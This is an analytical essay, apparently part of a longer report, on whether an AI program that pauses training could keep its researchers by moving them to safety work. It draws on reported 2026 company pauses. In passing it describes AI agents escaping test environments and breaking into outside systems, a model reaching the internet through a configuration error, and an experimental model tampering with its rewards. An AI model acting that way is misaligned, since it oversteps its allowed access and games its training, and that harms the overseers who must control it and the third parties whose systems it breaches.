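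The difficulty would return if the pause lasted longer than 18 months. Staff would expect new payments, and those with the best outside offers could demand more. The government would have to negotiate with the same people whose evidence it needed to judge whether the pause could end. It would be safer to have outside evaluators make that judgment, with pay that did not depend on their answer, and to settle the terms of any extension before the pause began.

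## Whether safety work would keep them

Besides paying its capability researchers, a paused program could give them safety work, much as the weapons laboratories gave their designers stockpile stewardship. This would raise m, the value of the interim work in the stay-or-leave condition. The engineer in the earlier example valued her interim work at $50,000 a year and would leave if she put the chance of a restart below 47%. That threshold would fall to about 13% if safety work were worth $150,000 a year to her, and rise to 63% if it were worth nothing.

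### What reassignment requires

There is plenty of safety work to do, but a program can only start as many projects as it has people to lead them. In the LessWrong discussion of pauses, one participant argued that a laboratory with a large safety effort could gradually move the rest of its staff into that work, while one with a tiny effort probably could not.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a pause leaves 300 people without their usual work and that each experienced safety researcher can guide two newcomers. A program with 50 safety researchers could place 100 people and would leave 200 idle, while a program with 150 could place everyone.

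Some skills transfer easily from capability research to safety work. AI companies train models partly through reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model is rewarded for good results on tasks called environments. The people who build environments learn how models cheat on them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment that used this knowledge, in which researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that rewarded cheating or could easily do so. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its test environment and was willing to tamper with its rewards. None of the company's public models tested in the same cybersecurity simulations behaved as badly. A capability researcher who builds environments would need little retraining to work on an experiment like this.

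Safety work is probably a worse fit for people who plan the largest training runs and recognize when one is going wrong. It gives them little practice at this, just as maintaining old weapons gives designers little practice at creating new ones. These people are also likely to belong to the core team, so the program might have the most trouble finding suitable work for the staff it most needs to keep.

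Safety work also uses a lot of computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring the company's models adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run them. A pause in large training runs would free thousands of processors, but managers would still have to decide who could use them. In 2023, OpenAI promised a new safety team 20% of the computing power the company had secured. One of the team's leaders, Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, complaining that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough, and joined Anthropic.

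Newcomers need managers who understand safety work, and these managers may be leaving too. OpenAI's head of safety and its ethics lead had recently left by August 2026, when the company was shifting resources toward safety, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*. The Financial Times had reported that OpenAI broke up the team that assessed catastrophic risks and gave its duties to senior staff elsewhere. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

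Finally, staff have to believe that their work matters. Unlike the engineers on NASA's "paper studies", safety researchers in a paused program would have a reason to care about their work if its results helped decide when training resumed. They would lose that reason if managers seemed determined to restart training regardless of the results, or if no result could ever meet the conditions for restarting.

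### Giving everyone a pause role

The proposal for "pause roles" in the LessWrong discussion would settle some of this in advance by giving each employee, in addition to their normal job, a research project or team to join if a pause began. The participant who suggested it doubted that large teams could switch quickly, and gave the start of the COVID pandemic as a rare exception. Many companies changed their work then, but they would have lost much of their income otherwise. An AI company unsure whether to pause would find it harder to persuade everyone to switch.

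The reader who compared the switch to a routine software reorganization conceded that companies seldom reorganize their largest teams, but thought it could be done. This reader also expected good researchers to already have ideas for safety projects that they had not made time for.

They disagree less than it seems, because moving people to a new team on paper is an ordinary reorganization, much quicker than making them productive there. Becoming productive in an unfamiliar field may take months, though prepared roles could shorten that time. For example, a researcher who had spent two weeks a year with her pause team would already know its tools and its manager.

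The proposal also acknowledges its main weakness, which is that the most useful work depends on what caused the pause. The program would need security engineers if models had escaped from their test environments, and researchers who could examine a model's internals if models had begun to deceive their testers. A program could prepare by assigning people a general field instead of a fixed project, and by revising the assignments as it learned more about its models.

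### What OpenAI's staff did in the summer of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its own research systems, OpenAI shut down a service that its training depended on and later restored it with much tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. When it announced the pause on 18 August, its largest planned RL run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company had never before paused any development over safety concerns.

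OpenAI has not said how many people's work stopped, but its figures on computing power give an indirect indication, at least for RL. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows that RL training fell sharply after 20 July, while teams adapted their work to the restricted systems. Until 6 August, most RL experiments on Astra, a powerful new model, tested the new safety and security measures.

On 7 August the company tightened the rules for Astra again because the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power used for RL on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but the amount used for other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the decrease. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computing power for RL, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

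OpenAI interprets this as researchers moving some of their training and experiments to models the new rules did not cover, and staff anecdotes supported that reading. So most of these researchers probably still had work, but much of it may have been ordinary capability research on other models. A partial halt like this makes it easier to keep researchers because they can continue the work they like. For the same reason, it may do little to slow capability research or move people into safety. Computing use is also an imperfect measure of how people spend their time, since a few researchers can use many processors.

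The restrictions stopped some safety work as well. In mid-August a significant number of Astra training runs and evaluations were still waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first, which would not have been necessary if all of that work had been able to continue. If a program moved 300 capability researchers to its safety teams on the first day of a pause, those teams could still be waiting for secure systems to run their own experiments on. Building those systems before the pause would help.

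### The 11 days in September

OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying it resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days later.

Staff used the pause to strengthen the company's defenses. They had teams of AI agents try to escape from the research environments, then fixed the previously unknown flaws that let the agents out. One flaw was in Brotli, a compression tool used by widely installed web software, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

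This work was useful for security engineers, but neither report describes what the people who design training runs did in those 11 days. The halt in internal use would also have affected researchers who were not training anything. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff had coding agents working about three eight-hour days for every day a person worked. Staff could perhaps have used older models, but many would have been slower without the best ones.

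OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in an interview between the two pauses that the company had slowed several training runs and made a very painful adjustment to many of its processes, according to Exame's *'Precisamos levar os riscos a sério'* (2026). He did not say these changes had led any staff to leave.

### How Anthropic moved its engineers

Anthropic moved people earlier and for longer. In early April 2026, about three months before the Hugging Face incident, it decided that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defenses, partly because a new model, Mythos, was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also moved from reinforcement learning and pretraining (the stage in which a model first learns from large amounts of data) to safeguards and security. Product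 teams stopped developing most new features.

Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its previous work. Most had met them by early summer, so the reassignment probably lasted two or three months for many people. Staff could see from the criteria what they had to do to get back to their own projects, which would have kept their estimate of p high. The criteria also gave every team a reason to declare its task finished too soon, so someone outside the team should check that they have been met.

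In April Anthropic also stopped making changes to its RL environments for about a month. While other staff rebuilt the underlying software, the people who had made the environments tested and repaired them. The company flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating. The people making the repairs did not have to join a new team or learn a new field, and the repairs improved their own later work. This may be the easiest kind of safety work to give capability researchers, though it lasts only until they have fixed the faults.

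On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests run by outside evaluators. It then paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning (RL) environments for several weeks and built an automated monitor for them. By the end of August most RL had resumed, but some environments still needed human review.

Anthropic admits that its spring effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside organizations. The company had moved a large group of capable people into security months before its next serious problem, but the problem occurred in a part of its work that they had not covered. Assigning pause roles in advance would carry the same risk.

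Anthropic's account is the best evidence so far that an AI company can move many technical staff to safety and security and then return them to their old jobs. But product engineers were easier to move than most researchers would be, since writing secure and reliable software is close to what they already did. Anthropic does not say how many researchers changed jobs, whether they had a choice, or whether any resigned. It also did not stop all training, so people who stayed in pretraining and RL still had their usual work.

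### Who left, and why

Neither company nor any departing employee is on record attributing a departure to these pauses. The OpenAI departures that made the news in October 2026 had other stated causes. But this is weak evidence that the pauses drove nobody away, because many researchers change jobs without explaining why, and someone who started looking in September might not have moved until the following year.

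OpenAI lost at least one senior researcher over resources before any of these halts. *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, a Financial Times report carried by the Irish Times, reports that the company had moved resources from experimental research to the language models behind ChatGPT. Researchers on other work were often denied the computing power they requested or given too little to test their ideas. One former senior employee said people outside the main projects felt like "a second-class citizen".

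Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, left in January 2026 after seven years. He wanted to study how a model could keep learning from new data without losing what it already knew. People close to him said the company's leaders had refused his requests for more staff and computing power, and that he and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had reached a stand-off. Pachocki reportedly doubted Tworek's scientific approach. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, denied that OpenAI had turned away from long-term research and said such work still received most of the company's computing power.

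The report connects two other departures to the same change in strategy, but their reasons seem different. Andrea Vallone, who studied how models should respond to users, joined Anthropic after receiving what two people called the "impossible" task of protecting users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT. The economist Tom Cunningham had left in 2025 and suggested that his team's research was becoming promotional.

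Tworek's case is closer to a pause than the others. He left because he could not do the research he wanted, and a pause would put many people in that position at once. Fear of losing his salary was probably not the reason, since he had a senior job at a rich company. But he had lost an argument about the company's direction and had no date by which he might get his way, whereas people in a pause might expect their work to resume. This is also a single case, and the report has no count of the researchers who were refused computing power and stayed.

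### Departures among safety staff

In early October 2026, around the time training resumed, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, during its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. He wrote that OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR, but that he believed he was dismissed for warning about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. The three said the dismissals could discourage colleagues from raising concerns, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

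OpenAI gives a different account. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, its research leaders said an investigation had found that the three researchers violated policies on handling sensitive information. They denied that the company fires anyone for raising concerns. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published its findings.

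These dismissals don't count as attrition, and nobody has connected them to the pauses. They matter here because a paused program would ask its capability researchers to start looking for dangerous faults in its own models and to share what they found with outside evaluators. If staff believed, rightly or wrongly, that colleagues had lost their jobs for doing this, many would be reluctant to move to safety work. A program could reduce the problem by writing down what staff may tell evaluators and letting someone outside management hear appeals.

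David Robinson, who led OpenAI's work on safety transparency, resigned after three and a half years at the company because he thought it was not careful enough. In an essay in The Atlantic, he argued that it tended to fix safety problems only after they appeared. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*, he thought he should have stayed to change this but found it nearly impossible because the company was moving so fast. In an interview in WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), the host describes "a trickle of employees" resigning from AI companies to warn of the danger.

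These departures are too few to measure attrition, but the people involved left companies that were moving too fast for them, so a genuine pause would have given them a reason to stay. The same pause might make someone like Tworek leave sooner. A state-backed program could therefore keep more of its safety staff while losing capability researchers, and its overall attrition rate would not show either change.

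### What the employees' letter shows

Many staff have publicly supported slowing down. In the summer of 2026, employees and leaders of AI companies signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, which Anthropic describes as a call for greater coordination on the pace of development. Anthropic says that many of its employees signed. SmarterX's company blog post *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training* reports that more than 1,300 employees of AI laboratories signed in total.

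If all 1,300 signers were among the 20,900 research and engineering staff that Zeki Data tracked, they made up about 6% of that group. Some signers probably had other jobs, which would lower the share of researchers who signed. But many who did not sign may have agreed with the letter or never seen it, so 6% is not an estimate of support for a pause.

Signing was also easy. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that all the frontier companies had joined the letter, so employees were not defying their employers. "Pacing" can also mean much less than a pause, and Axios notes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. As with the 2023 letter from OpenAI's staff, the signatures don't show what people would do once they had something to lose by their choice.

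The letter is better evidence about a coordinated pause than a unilateral one. People who want all the companies to slow down together may object strongly if only their own employer stops. Some of the people who would have to lead a pause also seem to prefer coordination. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki said in September he hoped the industry would slow down. At a staff meeting that month, Sam Altman discussed the possibility of pausing jointly with rivals, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Staff who trust their leaders' judgment would probably find a pause easier to accept if those leaders had argued for it beforehand.

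### Safety work that improves capabilities

One objection to reassigning capability researchers to safety work is that they might continue to advance capabilities under that label. The boundary between the two kinds of work is unclear. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of which answers are better, began partly as safety research and then helped turn language models into useful products. Anthropic's repairs to its RL environments made cheating less likely, but models should also learn more from well-made tasks.

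Capability researchers would probably most enjoy work near the boundary between safety and capability research, and that work would probably also best preserve their skills. A program that banned all such work might lose them, but if it allowed all of it, the pause could achieve little, and rival developers or governments might reasonably doubt that the program had paused.

A program can limit the problem. It could keep the ban on large training runs whatever their stated purpose, so researchers could develop a new method but not use it to build a stronger model. It could also have people outside the research teams approve projects, and favor security, monitoring and evaluation, which usually add less to what a model can do. Some advances in capabilities would still happen, and the program would use them when it restarted. This may be acceptable if safety improves more during the pause than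 capabilities do. OpenAI's experience in August suggests that unrestricted work on other models could advance capabilities more than safety research would.

### When AI agents do the safety work

The other objection is that AI agents may soon leave too little safety work for people. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, and its agents already found many of the flaws in September. If a few engineers can direct hundreds of agents, a program's leaders cannot count on security work to occupy all the researchers idled by a pause.

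Agents still need a lot of supervision. OpenAI found that someone had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents also did very little of the high-level planning. At Anthropic in the spring of 2026, automated reviews flagged more faulty environments than staff could judge or fix, and some human reviewers dismissed real faults as false alarms. Capability researchers who knew the environments well could have helped with both problems.

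Agents might make reassignment easier by helping people learn an unfamiliar field. At OpenAI, fewer researchers now go to colleagues for technical help, and one team has stopped its help sessions because so few people came. A researcher who moved to security could presumably get much of her basic training from agents.

A pause might also forbid the use of the most capable agents, as OpenAI's did in September. The program would then need more people for the same work, at least until it could trust the agents again. The program should decide early what its agents may do during a pause, because staff roles would otherwise be hard to plan. As agents improve, the program may need fewer people even for judgment and supervision, so a role that looked secure at the start of a long pause might not last until the end.

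### Why 11 days say little about a year

Nobody has reported that OpenAI or Anthropic cut anyone's pay during these pauses. Staff could reasonably expect to return to their usual work soon, so both g and p were high in the stay-or-leave condition. An employee who disliked the interim work lost little by waiting a few weeks, and probably could not have found a new job much faster.

Even a large rise in attrition would have been hard for outsiders to notice. A staff of 1,000 loses about five people in 11 days at a yearly attrition rate of 15%, and about 15 people at 40%. Over a full year, it would lose 150 people at the lower rate and 400 at the higher one. A count of resignations during the pause would also leave out anyone who decided to leave then but resigned later, after finding another job.

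The interim work would change too. In the first weeks of a halt, staff have obvious faults to repair and can see the results. A year later, the program would probably have fixed the most urgent ones. Alignment research would still have plenty of unanswered questions, but progress on them might be slow, and some people who had been glad to help in an emergency would not want to make it their career. Others might come to prefer it and never return to capability research, which would be good for safety but a loss to the team that had to restart training.

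Before it had to pause, a state-backed program could learn more about whether safety work would keep its researchers. It could move some capability researchers to safety work for six months or a year while training continued, and record how many returned, how many chose to remain in safety, and how many left for a rival. A trial with only volunteers would overestimate retention, so the program would need to include people who would rather have stayed where they were.
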